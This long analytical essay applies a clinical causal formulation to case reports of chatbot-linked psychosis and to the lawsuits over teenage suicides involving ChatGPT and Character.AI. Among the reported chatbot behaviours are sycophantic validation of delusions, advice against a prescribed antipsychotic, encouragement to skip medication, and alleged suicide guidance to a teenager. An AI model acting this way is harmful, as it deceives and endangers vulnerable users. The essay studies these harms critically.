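| Longstanding "magical thinking" | Predisposing, user | Her own later account | Estimated, medium |
| Model's tendency to agree | Predisposing, AI system | Other research on GPT-4o | Known, medium |
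| Severe sleep loss | Precipitating, user | Clinical history | Estimated, high |
| On-call work | Precipitating, setting | Clinical history | Known, medium |
| Replies about "resurrection" tools | Precipitating or perpetuating, AI system | Chat log | Known, medium |
| Reply that she was not crazy | Perpetuating, AI system | Chat log | Known, medium |
| Warnings that it could not replace him | Protective, AI system | Chat log | Known, low |
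| Antipsychotic, sleep and no stimulant | Protective, setting | Hospital record | Known, high |

The company level is empty because a hospital has no evidence about how OpenAI tested or released the model.

The replies about resurrection tools are hard to classify. She was already looking for a version of her brother that she was "supposed to find", so the idea seems to have been hers. The replies may have helped to precipitate the delusion if she was still only hoping at that point, but they could only have perpetuated it if she already believed it. Her full chat log might show when her hope became a belief, but the published excerpts don't.

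Three months later she fell ill again, which allows a rough comparison between the two episodes. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. She had gone back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and was using it as a kind of therapist. Her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". After air travel disrupted her sleep, the belief about her brother returned, and she also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered in hospital within three days, again on cariprazine.

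Short sleep and the stimulant were present in both episodes. The chatbot's encouragement was mostly limited to the first, since Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose "largely without encouragement". They take this as support for the possibility that the chatbot's role was coincidental. The second episode does show that she could become deluded without much flattery, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot's earlier replies contributed to the first. Two episodes can have different sufficient causes, and by the second she had already been psychotic once and was no longer protected by an antipsychotic. Pierre and colleagues concluded from the first episode's chat logs that the chatbot had helped her delusions to form, but a rating above medium seems hard to defend.

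Other authors' summaries of the case leave out much of this detail. A table in *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) says the case demonstrates relapse after she returned to the chatbot and stopped antipsychotics. It omits the stimulant, the flight and the less compliant model, so a reader would naturally conclude that the chatbot had made her ill twice.

The best single explanation is sleep loss, which came shortly before both episodes. A clinician who accepted it would have told her to protect her sleep around night shifts and flights, and that alone might have prevented the second admission. The formulation also gives reasons to be cautious about restarting a stimulant while stopping an antipsychotic, and to agree on some limit to chatbot use at night.

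A developer would learn nothing from the sleep explanation. The formulation points to a model that gave a correct warning and then undermined it. OpenAI could test for that by having a simulated bereaved user press the model for several hours and checking whether the model sticks to what it said at the start.

### A week after the mushrooms

Shah and Morrin describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He had gambling debts and stress at work, and a parent had died a few years earlier. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid preparation of the same drug, about a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers.

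Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked at length with GPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". The conversation began with questions about magic mushrooms and moved on to leaving his job for a career in music, whether he had "completed life", and whether he had created a parallel universe. After about a week his partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department. He refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him.

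Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he accepted olanzapine, took sleeping tablets, saw a psychologist and followed a care plan that included "no ChatGPT". His sleep became normal and his grandiose ideas receded over two weeks. He then spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private unit. He was still mildly manic when he arrived and stopped taking olanzapine there, but he recovered without it.

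| Factor | P and level | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, work stress and bereavement | Predisposing, user | Clinical history | Known, low |
| Trust built up over years of using AI | Predisposing, user | His own later account | Estimated, medium |
| Model's tendency to agree | Predisposing, AI system | Other research on GPT-4o | Known, medium |
| Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol | Precipitating, user | Clinical history | Known, high |
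| Almost no sleep for six nights | Perpetuating, user | Clinical history | Estimated, high |
| Replies that described mania as awakening | Perpetuating, AI system | Transcript | Known, medium |
| Advice against olanzapine | Perpetuating, AI system | Transcript and his own statement | Known, medium |
| Advice to sleep and keep his job for now | Protective, AI system | Transcript | Known, low |
| Partner and friend went with him to hospital | Protective, setting | Clinical history | Known, high |
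| Ward, medication and ban on ChatGPT | Protective, setting | Hospital record | Known, high as a package |

The drugs alone explain the episode very well. The man took them just before his symptoms began, they can produce mania, and he recovered while staying off psychedelics. Shah and Morrin consider them the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. However, he had taken psilocybin and ketamine a few times a year before, apparently without such a result. The large dose or the mixture may explain the difference. The chatbot probably didn't start the episode, since the transcript begins after he took the drugs.

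The chatbot's replies may help to explain why the episode continued. When the patient asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight and treated his question as a sign of strength, so his doubt about his own state became evidence that he was well. When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that other people could mistake an "inner awakening" for mania or psychosis.

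His refusal of olanzapine can also be treated as a separate presenting problem, and the evidence that the chatbot contributed is stronger there. It had advised him against the drug, and he cited that advice when he turned the drug down. But he refused olanzapine again weeks later, in the private unit, after he had agreed to stay off ChatGPT. He may simply have disliked the medicine and quoted whatever supported him.

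A clinician who considered only his drug use would have treated the mania and advised him to avoid psychedelics, which covers most of what he needed. The formulation also gives the clinician a reason to read the chats, find out what the chatbot had advised about medication, and restrict his access for a while. The restriction limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights, but Shah and Morrin judged it proportionate because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about chatbot use and the ban was temporary. It is unclear how much the restriction helped, since it started alongside the medication, better sleep and an orderly ward.

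The formulation identifies a specific fault for OpenAI to address, the model's advice against a prescribed antipsychotic, whereas the single cause would fall outside OpenAI's responsibility. The model also told the patient to sleep, not to quit his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts, so a test that only looked for sensible advice somewhere in the conversation would have passed it. The patient reports that he later put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This is a crude version of the counterfactual test, because the second model had none of the preceding conversation.

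### A girl with a fever

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), a short conference abstract, describes a harder case. A 13-year-old girl's parents brought her to an emergency department in Britain after she had had a runny nose, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour for a week. She had a fast pulse and a slight fever. She believed she had special importance and that others could hear her thoughts, and she heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

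Her parents took her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had told her, falsely, that someone she liked felt the same way. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

Fever and confusion together with new psychosis can be signs of brain inflammation, which needs urgent and quite different treatment. Doctors admitted her to a children's ward and investigated extensively, but found no underlying physical disease. Aquilina still thinks the patient probably had a viral illness. The abstract doesn't list the tests, so readers can't judge how firmly they excluded other explanations. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment at home with olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed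 bipolar disorder.

Aquilina uses two of the five headings herself. The predisposing factors include earlier anxiety and depression and a family history of mood disorder, and the precipitating factors include school pressure and romantic rejection. The girl had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

If the analyst counts only events from the two weeks before the illness as precipitating factors, as in Martin's case, the virus qualifies but the start of the chatbot use does not. The three months of chatting belong under "predisposing", unless dated messages show that something changed just before she fell ill. Lost sleep may be the most plausible way the chatbot could have contributed to the illness. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to it, "like a replacement friend". A video game could have disrupted her sleep just as much, but the chatbot also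 told her that she had powers.

The replies about ancestors resemble the voices she heard, but this is good evidence only about where the subject matter of her delusion came from, not about how much the replies contributed to her becoming delusional. People with mania tend to become grandiose about something, and she had spent months discussing ancestors.

In hindsight, bipolar disorder is the best single explanation, and that diagnosis would have led to much the same medication and follow-up. On the night she arrived, a physical illness was the best candidate, and the doctors were right to look for one before anybody studied the chats. The formulation adds sleep, energy drinks, bullying and loneliness to the plan for preventing another episode. It would also give a developer reason to limit long night-time sessions for children and to stop the model from inventing a real person's feelings.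 Aquilina concludes that unregulated access to chatbots, combined with other factors, is an emerging risk for precipitating or perpetuating serious mental illness. In this girl's case, there is only weak evidence that it perpetuated or hastened an illness, and even weaker evidence that it caused one.

### When the illness comes first

Her case raises the problem of reverse causation, in which the developing illness causes the heavy chatbot use. Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the report on the 26-year-old woman, illustrates this in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* with a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of mania, and nobody would suggest banning showers to prevent it. Chatbot use could be a similar sign, or it could make an episode worse or bring it on sooner.

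The order of events can partly show what role a chatbot played. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors prescribed paliperidone tablets, but after six weeks he had improved little. By then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah.

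A peer-support worker won his trust and learned that Noah had endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The team moved him to long-acting injections and explained how chatbots come to agree with people. He and the team agreed that he would delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory, use it only for brief supervised tasks and join an in-person support group. His delusions weakened over about three months.

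The chatbot can't have precipitated his psychosis, because his delusions came before the heavy use, but it could have perpetuated it by contributing to the missed doses. The injections addressed the missed doses directly, and his stability closely followed how reliably he received them. This is fairly good evidence that missing tablets had kept him ill, but he might have skipped them even without Noah, since many people with psychosis skip their medication. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that poor insight may also have contributed.

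The start of an illness is harder to date when it is gradual. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* reports that in most cases anxiety, depression and irritability appear two to four weeks before the first delusions or hallucinations. An analyst therefore needs to know how much someone used chatbots before that period, which usually means asking for at least two months of logs. The girl's three months of messages make it less likely that her chatting was merely an early symptom of mania. They don't rule out a third possibility, that loneliness led her to use the chatbot and separately led to the illness.

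### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous sort these cases differently in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Their typology concerns the role of the AI system. The Division of Digital Psychiatry, Torous's group at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, gives these definitions:

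- A catalyst precipitates new symptoms in a previously healthy person.
- An amplifier worsens psychiatric symptoms that already exist.
- A coauthor takes part in developing a harmful narrative.
- An object is what the delusion is about.

In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous describes a chatbot as the object of a delusion when, for example, someone developing schizophrenia comes to believe it has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. A chatbot is an amplifier when, for example, someone has been managing an established illness well until a fake romance with the chatbot keeps them awake all night. His example of a coauthor is the chatbot that encouraged a young man's plan to kill the Queen before he broke into Windsor Castle in 2021.

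A catalyst is roughly a precipitating factor, and an amplifier is usually a perpetuating one. A coauthor can be either. "Object" has no equivalent among the five Ps, because it describes the content of a belief and not its cause. This is an advantage of the typology, because a clinician who applied it to the 13-year-old's case would have had to ask whether the chatbot did more than supply the subject of the belief.

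The problem is that the roles overlap. Catalyst and amplifier depend on the patient's history, coauthor on what happened in the conversation, and object on what the patient believes. The case of the 26-year-old woman fits all four to some extent. She had never been psychotic (catalyst), she already had depression and anxiety (amplifier), the chatbot helped to develop the story about her brother (coauthor), and she believed that it was testing her (object). The chatbot could count as an amplifier under the published definition, which mentions existing psychiatric symptoms, but not under the one Torous gives in the interview, which restricts the role to people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions.

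In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) applied the typology to patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Among those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a coauthor in none. The remaining case fitted no role.

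The absence of coauthors may be due more to the limits of medical notes than to how chatbots behave. Seeing a narrative develop over many exchanges requires a record of those exchanges, and a doctor might write only that the patient had been using ChatGPT a lot. The total of 28 is probably also too low, because a search of the notes can find only what clinicians asked about and wrote down.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who used AI for ordinary things such as recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. The two groups had similar median ages, so age doesn't explain the difference. Reverse causation might explain it, if people use chatbots most intensely while they are trying to make sense of strange new experiences.

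Torous regards catalyst cases as very rare, and would like clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst instead of whether a case is "AI psychosis". This is a better question, but a clinician who asked only that would have answered "no" for the 19-year-old and might never have learned about the skipped doses.

### How much the reviews and case reports can show

Other reviewers mostly agree with Olisaeloka and colleagues that the person, the platform and the circumstances interact. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* relies on Zubin and Spring's 1977 stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis begins when stress exceeds what a person can adapt to, and less stress is needed in more vulnerable people. A chatbot that is available all night could add to the stress by reducing the user's sleep, and could also replace friends who would have disagreed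 with the user.

Augustin and colleagues focus on the platform. They propose an "amplification spiral" in which a chatbot mirrors the user's language, builds new material from the user's own ideas and history, and validates the result. They also think that delusions may develop differently in people with and without an earlier psychotic illness. They suggest that a previously healthy person may be more like someone drawn into a conspiracy theory or a cult. If so, the two groups may need different help, and a formulation that takes its predisposing factors from schizophrenia research could miss what mattered for previously healthy people.

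The reviewers' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they draw on many of the same cases. They repeatedly cite the report on the 26-year-old woman. Hamilton Morrin also co-wrote both the report on the man who took mushrooms and the review by Augustin and colleagues. Augustin and colleagues write that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* makes no causal claims.

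More case reports of the same kind would not show whether chatbot use causes delusions. Shah and Morrin cite an estimate by OpenAI that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With that many unwell people using one product, some will have long, strange conversations shortly before they enter hospital, even if the conversations have no effect on them. Clinicians also write up the striking cases and do not see the heavy users who stay well.

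*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* proposes a more useful study. It would measure people's hours of use, night-time use and emotional involvement, along with vulnerabilities such as past trauma and poor sleep, and test whether chatbot use and vulnerabilities together predict symptoms better than either alone. The results would begin to replace the invented rates for vulnerable users and sycophantic models with real ones. Sarma's group at the University of California, San Francisco, is collecting psychiatric patients' chat logs to look for signs of illness, but it too will need logs from people who are well.

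A single case can still count against a general claim, such as the claim that understanding AI protects people from these delusions. Pierre and colleagues describe a patient who had studied language models, worked with them, and understood them well. They suggest studying whether better "AI literacy" would help prevent such delusions, and they cite research linking poor knowledge of AI to greater enthusiasm for using it.

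## Deaths disputed in court

Doctors published those cases with almost no information about the company behind the chatbot. Lawyers can learn more, because a lawsuit lets them demand a company's test results, internal messages and chat logs. Each side also looks for mistakes in the other's case, but both select their evidence in order to win.

Two American lawsuits concern the suicides of teenage boys. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine are suing the maker of ChatGPT in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, on 11 April 2025. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The Raine case is the better test of the five Ps because both sides have said publicly what they think caused the death.

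### The parents' account

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines' lawyers write that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. Late that autumn he told it that he felt anxious and numb, that his grandmother and his dog had recently died, and that he thought about suicide. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, often past two in the morning. The lawyers allege that the chatbot gave him practical information about suicide, treated his wish to die as reasonable and discouraged him from letting his family know.

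Much of the complaint concerns why ChatGPT replied this way. Adam used GPT-4o, and the lawyers object to its human-like manner, its flattery and its memory, which stored personal details and which OpenAI had switched on by default. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week before launching the model in May 2024, and that it relaxed its rules on self-harm twice. Originally, the model was meant to refuse such conversations. From May 2024 it was meant to continue them without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, according to the lawyers, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. OpenAI could stop conversations automatically, as it did when users asked for copyrighted text, but it never stopped one of Adam's.

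An analyst would class the memory, the flattery and the short testing period as predisposing factors, at the levels of the AI system and the company. The February change may be the precipitating factor, and the replies are perpetuating factors. The ability to stop a conversation is a protective factor that OpenAI did not use.

The lawyers write that after the February change Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. But they also write that the chatbot was discussing suicide methods with him by January, so the change can't have started those conversations, though it may have made them worse. OpenAI could investigate this by giving the model the same messages under the old and new rules.

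The lawyers also report a tenfold increase in messages that mentioned self-harm. If that covers the same months, the increase in chatting alone would roughly account for it, and the share of messages about self-harm may hardly have changed. That wouldn't make the conversations any safer, but it would be a reason to examine the hours he spent on them as well as what the chatbot wrote.

The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence of flattery. OpenAI wrote this about the update it began releasing on 24 April 2025, almost two weeks after Adam died. The admission therefore doesn't show that the version he used was sycophantic, though it may have been. His transcript and tests of that version would be better evidence.

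The lawyers have stronger evidence for their claims about long conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. The complaint also cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. When tested on requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single messages and 73.5% on conversations. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model that fails about a quarter of the conversation tests needs an additional safeguard.

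It is less clear which safeguard failed. The lawyers argue that OpenAI's systems detected Adam's crisis for months, but they report that its moderation software gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm risk of 0%. Both may be true if detection was inconsistent. A company would have to improve software that missed the danger, but if the software detected it and nothing followed, someone would have to decide what should happen after a warning.

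### OpenAI's account

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), its lawyers wrote that Adam had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts. They said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also cited messages in which he said he had repeatedly asked people for help and been ignored.

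OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's lawyers argue that, to the extent anything caused it, his misuse of the product proximately did so, at least in part. The company's terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide or self-harm.

In OpenAI's account, the earlier suicidal thoughts are a predisposing factor in the user, the unanswered requests for help are a perpetuating factor in the setting, and the referrals are a protective factor in the AI system. Both sides list predisposing factors, but the parents' are facts about the product and OpenAI's are facts about their son.

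Earlier suicidal thoughts would help explain why Adam was at risk when most teenagers who used ChatGPT were not. They don't explain why he died in April 2025, since most people who have such thoughts for years do not die by suicide. The evidence OpenAI's lawyers quote is Adam's own account of his past, written to a chatbot during a crisis. Medical records or people who knew him at the time might support or correct that account, including his statement that people had ignored him. That statement may describe how alone he felt more accurately than what others did.

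The hundred referrals and the harmful replies could both be real. The parents' lawyers count thousands of chats, so most of them could have contained no referral. The total also doesn't show when the referrals were made, so an analyst would want to know whether they became rarer over the months and whether some appeared in the same replies as the material the parents complain about. A referral offers less protection if the same conversation continues for another hour than if it leads to another person becoming involved.

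The breach of the terms is harder to place in the formulation. OpenAI's lawyers attribute it to Adam, but the formulation already includes his messages to ChatGPT about suicide. Calling them a breach brings in a rule but not another cause. The terms could count as a protective factor at the company level, since they forbid the kind of conversation that took place. In that case they failed, and an analyst would ask who was supposed to enforce them.

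Outsiders can't settle much of this by reading the chats, because both sides have published only extracts. OpenAI says the complaint used selected portions that need more context, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

### What the two sides agree on

A formulation of Adam's case needs a presenting problem that covers more than the day he died, because perpetuating factors can only act on a problem that continues over time. A reasonable choice is the suicidal crisis that he described to ChatGPT from late 2024 and that ended in his death. This choice leaves open whether he had earlier crises, as OpenAI's lawyers allege.

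The table gives the legal status of each factor instead of the confidence ratings used for Martin. "Alleged" means one side asserts something but no court has decided it. "Denied" means the other side has publicly rejected it. Except in the last row, the status covers only whether the factor was present.

| Factor | P and level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT | Predisposing, user | Alleged by OpenAI |
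| Memory, human-like manner and flattery in GPT-4o | Predisposing, AI system | Alleged by the parents |
| One week of safety testing before launch | Predisposing, company | Alleged by the parents |
| Relaxed rules on self-harm, February 2025 | Precipitating, company | Alleged by the parents |
| Conversations with ChatGPT about suicide | Perpetuating, user and AI system | Undisputed |
| Replies that supported his wish to die | Perpetuating, AI system | Alleged by the parents |
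| Requests for help that he said people ignored | Perpetuating, setting | Alleged by OpenAI |
| Misuse of ChatGPT | Perpetuating, user | Alleged by OpenAI, denied by the parents' lawyer |
| More than 100 referrals to help | Protective, AI system | Alleged by OpenAI |
| Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | Protective but unreliable, AI system | Undisputed in general, alleged by the parents in his case |
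| ChatGPT's contribution to his death | All entries for the AI system and company | Alleged by the parents, denied by OpenAI |

No entry is marked "found by a court". On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raine case with eleven other suits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them together (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the cases until the new judge took over. It did not address what caused any of the deaths.

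By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman is now hearing them. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because the stricter rules of product liability would not apply to a service. The Raine case appears to have had no verdict or settlement so far.

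Grouping the suits may help with part of the formulation, because facts about how OpenAI designed and tested its models bear on many of the cases and lawyers can gather that evidence once. The facts about each user still have to be gathered separately. For instance, one of the newer suits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. By then OpenAI had introduced parental controls, which Carrier Management (2025) describes as letting parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts about possible distress. An analyst would need to know whether anyone had switched them on for his account.

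### The Florida ruling

Garcia's case had earlier produced an important ruling, though not on the cause of her son's death. She alleged that Sewell became addicted to Character.AI and that his mental health declined significantly. He died less than a year after he began using the app, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Garcia sued the company, the app's two founders and Google, and her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

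The defendants first responded by asking the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot is a service and that the First Amendment protects its output as speech, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. This response offered no rival account of the causes. An analyst could add almost nothing to a formulation from it, because the argument would apply equally to a user with a long psychiatric history and a user with none.

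On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing Garcia, points out that the judge found the allegations about Google's help and knowledge sufficient, which here means sufficient for the claims to continue. Almost every factor in a formulation of Sewell's case would still be labelled "alleged".

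The judge's reasoning shows how the law can separate factors that belong to the same causal category. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her statement that the harmful interactions were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from those defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A feature that lets a child chat all night is part of the design, whereas a particular sentence from a character might count as expression. In a formulation, both could be perpetuating factors, and the sentence might be the more important one.

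### What the law asks

A jury in the Raine case would have to decide whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death, but it would not have to explain the death. Liability involves several narrower questions.

One question for the court is whether OpenAI did anything wrong or sold a defective product. The parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that courts examining the design of AI products also consider warnings, default settings, foreseeable misuse and possible alternatives. A formulation has no equivalent step, so Martin's lost job belonged in his whether or not his employer had treated him badly.

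The jury would also have to decide whether any wrongdoing or defect caused the harm. Under the but-for test, the answer depends on which alternative the jury compares with what happened. OpenAI's emphasis on earlier risk suggests an alternative in which Adam never used ChatGPT, but the parents' design claim requires one in which he used a safer version. He might have been suicidal in either case and still have survived with the safer version.

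It is also unclear what the safer version would have done. The original rule was to refuse, but a teenager who meets a refusal may stop telling anyone. A chatbot that listened, withheld practical information and brought in another person might have done better than one following either set of rules. To win on this point, the parents would need evidence about a specific alternative as well as the faults of the model he used.

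California juries usually have to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would think it had contributed more than trivially. The conduct normally has to pass the but-for test too, although courts make an exception for cases like that of the two hunters, in which either shot would have been enough. The plaintiff has to show that all this is more likely than not. Because a jury has to reach a verdict, it can't leave a factor at "medium" and wait for better evidence, as an analyst can.

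Proximate cause concerns how far responsibility should extend. A defendant may escape liability if the harm was too remote or unforeseeable, even though it would not have happened without him. Plaintiffs have often had difficulty proving proximate cause in suicide cases, because courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain between the defendant's conduct and the death. Courts made exceptions, for example for a hospital that had a duty to keep a suicidal patient safe. Whether a chatbot company has a similar duty to a user who tells its product about suicidal thoughts is a question of law and policy, which cannot be answered from a transcript.

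Comparative fault rules then determine how much a claimant recovers, and they vary by state, so injuries with the same causes can lead to different payments. Suppose a jury sets an injured adult's damages at $1 million and finds her 60% at fault. She would receive $400,000 in California but generally nothing in Florida, where a law passed in 2023 bars damages in most such cases if the claimant is more than half at fault.

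These percentages must add up to 100 because they divide a single sum of money. The shares of cases attributable to different causes don't have to total 100, and they came to 160% in the earlier example with invented rates. So a jury that finds a company 40% at fault has not found that the company's actions made up 40% of the causes. Jurors also judge a child's conduct against that of a careful child of the same age, a standard that has no place in a formulation.

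It is not yet clear how juries will apply this to chatbots. In *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, the lawyer Yaghoubtil said that he was particularly interested in how courts would divide fault between companies and users, and that such litigation "has not been tested".

A formulation can still help a court by showing which claims about cause need evidence. An analyst can also use evidence that a court would restrict. Courts often refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. That reason doesn't apply to an analyst, who can ask whether OpenAI's later parental controls would have made a difference to Adam.

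### Blaming the victim

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam. The five Ps could draw the same criticism. Analysts use them to identify what made the harm more likely beforehand, and those trained on clinical cases will look first at the user. The resulting list of illnesses, losses and bad nights may closely resemble a company's defence.

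The available evidence can also skew a formulation towards the person who died. A chat log can contain months of that person's most private thoughts, while the company's reasons for a design decision may be in emails that nobody outside the company has read. An analyst who works honestly from this evidence could end up with ten entries about a dead teenager, who can't correct them, and two about the company.

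The usual reply is that a foreseeable vulnerability is a reason to have safeguards. People put fences around swimming pools because small children can't swim, and a child's inability to swim doesn't excuse a missing fence. A company can know that some of its chatbot's many users will be suicidal without knowing which ones.

The counterargument is even stronger in Adam's case because he told the chatbot. If ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says, it repeatedly gave the kind of reply meant for somebody in danger. The company's best evidence that it protected him is therefore also evidence that the danger was detectable. A model's reply is not the same as an employee's knowledge, but the company decides whether such replies lead to further action.

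A vulnerability can strengthen the claim that a product caused the harm. In the earlier invented example, eight in ten cases among vulnerable users of the sycophantic model depended on that model, as did half the cases among its other users. If a court accepted such figures as evidence about an individual, a vulnerable user's claim would pass the "more likely than not" test, while another user's would fall just short.

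That result depends on the two factors making each other worse. If vulnerable users had nine cases per 100,000 with the ordinary model and ten with the sycophantic one, only one case in ten would depend on the sycophantic model, and a company could fairly say that most of the users who fell ill would have done so anyway. So a user's vulnerability doesn't settle whether the product mattered. Nobody yet has the real rates needed to know which example is closer to the truth.

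The first reply resembles the eggshell-skull rule in law, under which someone who wrongfully injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the full injury, even if a sturdier person would have been barely hurt. The plaintiff must still prove that the defendant did something wrong and that it caused the injury.

I think the foreseeability argument succeeds where a company could have expected the vulnerability and had a practical way to protect people who had it. The argument is much weaker when the user never revealed the danger and no reasonable test would have found it.

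A second reply is that explaining a death differs from assigning fault for it. This is correct, so a formulation can mention Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts without suggesting he was at fault for having them. But people tend to single out one of several causes as the one to blame, and a lawyer may quote the user's row of a grid without the other three rows. A disclaimer at the top that the analysis assigns no blame would not prevent this.

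The second reply is therefore sound but insufficient, and the analyst has to write the formulation differently. She can hold user-level entries to the same standard of evidence as the others, and leave out private facts that would not change any safeguard. Where the company's records are missing, she can write "not disclosed" in the grid so that readers don't take an empty box to mean that nothing went wrong. She can also describe each vulnerability and the product's response to it in the same sentence. "He told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and the conversations continued" is harder to use against Adam than "He had recurring suicidal thoughts", and it identifies something a developer can change.

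Leaving out the vulnerabilities would protect the dead from some unfair readings, but it would make other users less safe. A company that doesn't know that suicidal teenagers are at particular risk has less reason to test its models on long conversations with them. Adam's parents are asking the court for damages and for safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users, and nobody can design those safeguards without saying what makes a user vulnerable.

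## What AI incident taxonomies record about causes

The public AI Incident Database also has an entry on Adam Raine's death, *Incident 1192* (2025). In it, a computer program classified the AI as the main cause, the outcome as unintentional, and the timing as after the product's release.

Three answers seem too few to describe a case whose formulation had ten factors. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, too many to compare by reading a written account of each. Labels make the incidents comparable, but the main taxonomies and reporting forms differ considerably in how much information about causes they preserve.

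### Technical failures and main causes

Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022)
presents a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures that is designed around this problem. An expert reads the public reports and records what the system was for, such as recognising faces, what technology it used, and which technical failures may have led to the harm. The goal is nearly always known and the technology often is, but the expert usually has to infer the failure. The expert therefore marks each label "known" or "potential" and can attach the passage that supports it.

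This is close to the confidence ratings in Martin's grid, except that one mark covers both whether a failure was present and whether it contributed. The causes are also all technical, so an expert could record that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations, but not that the company tested them for only a week.

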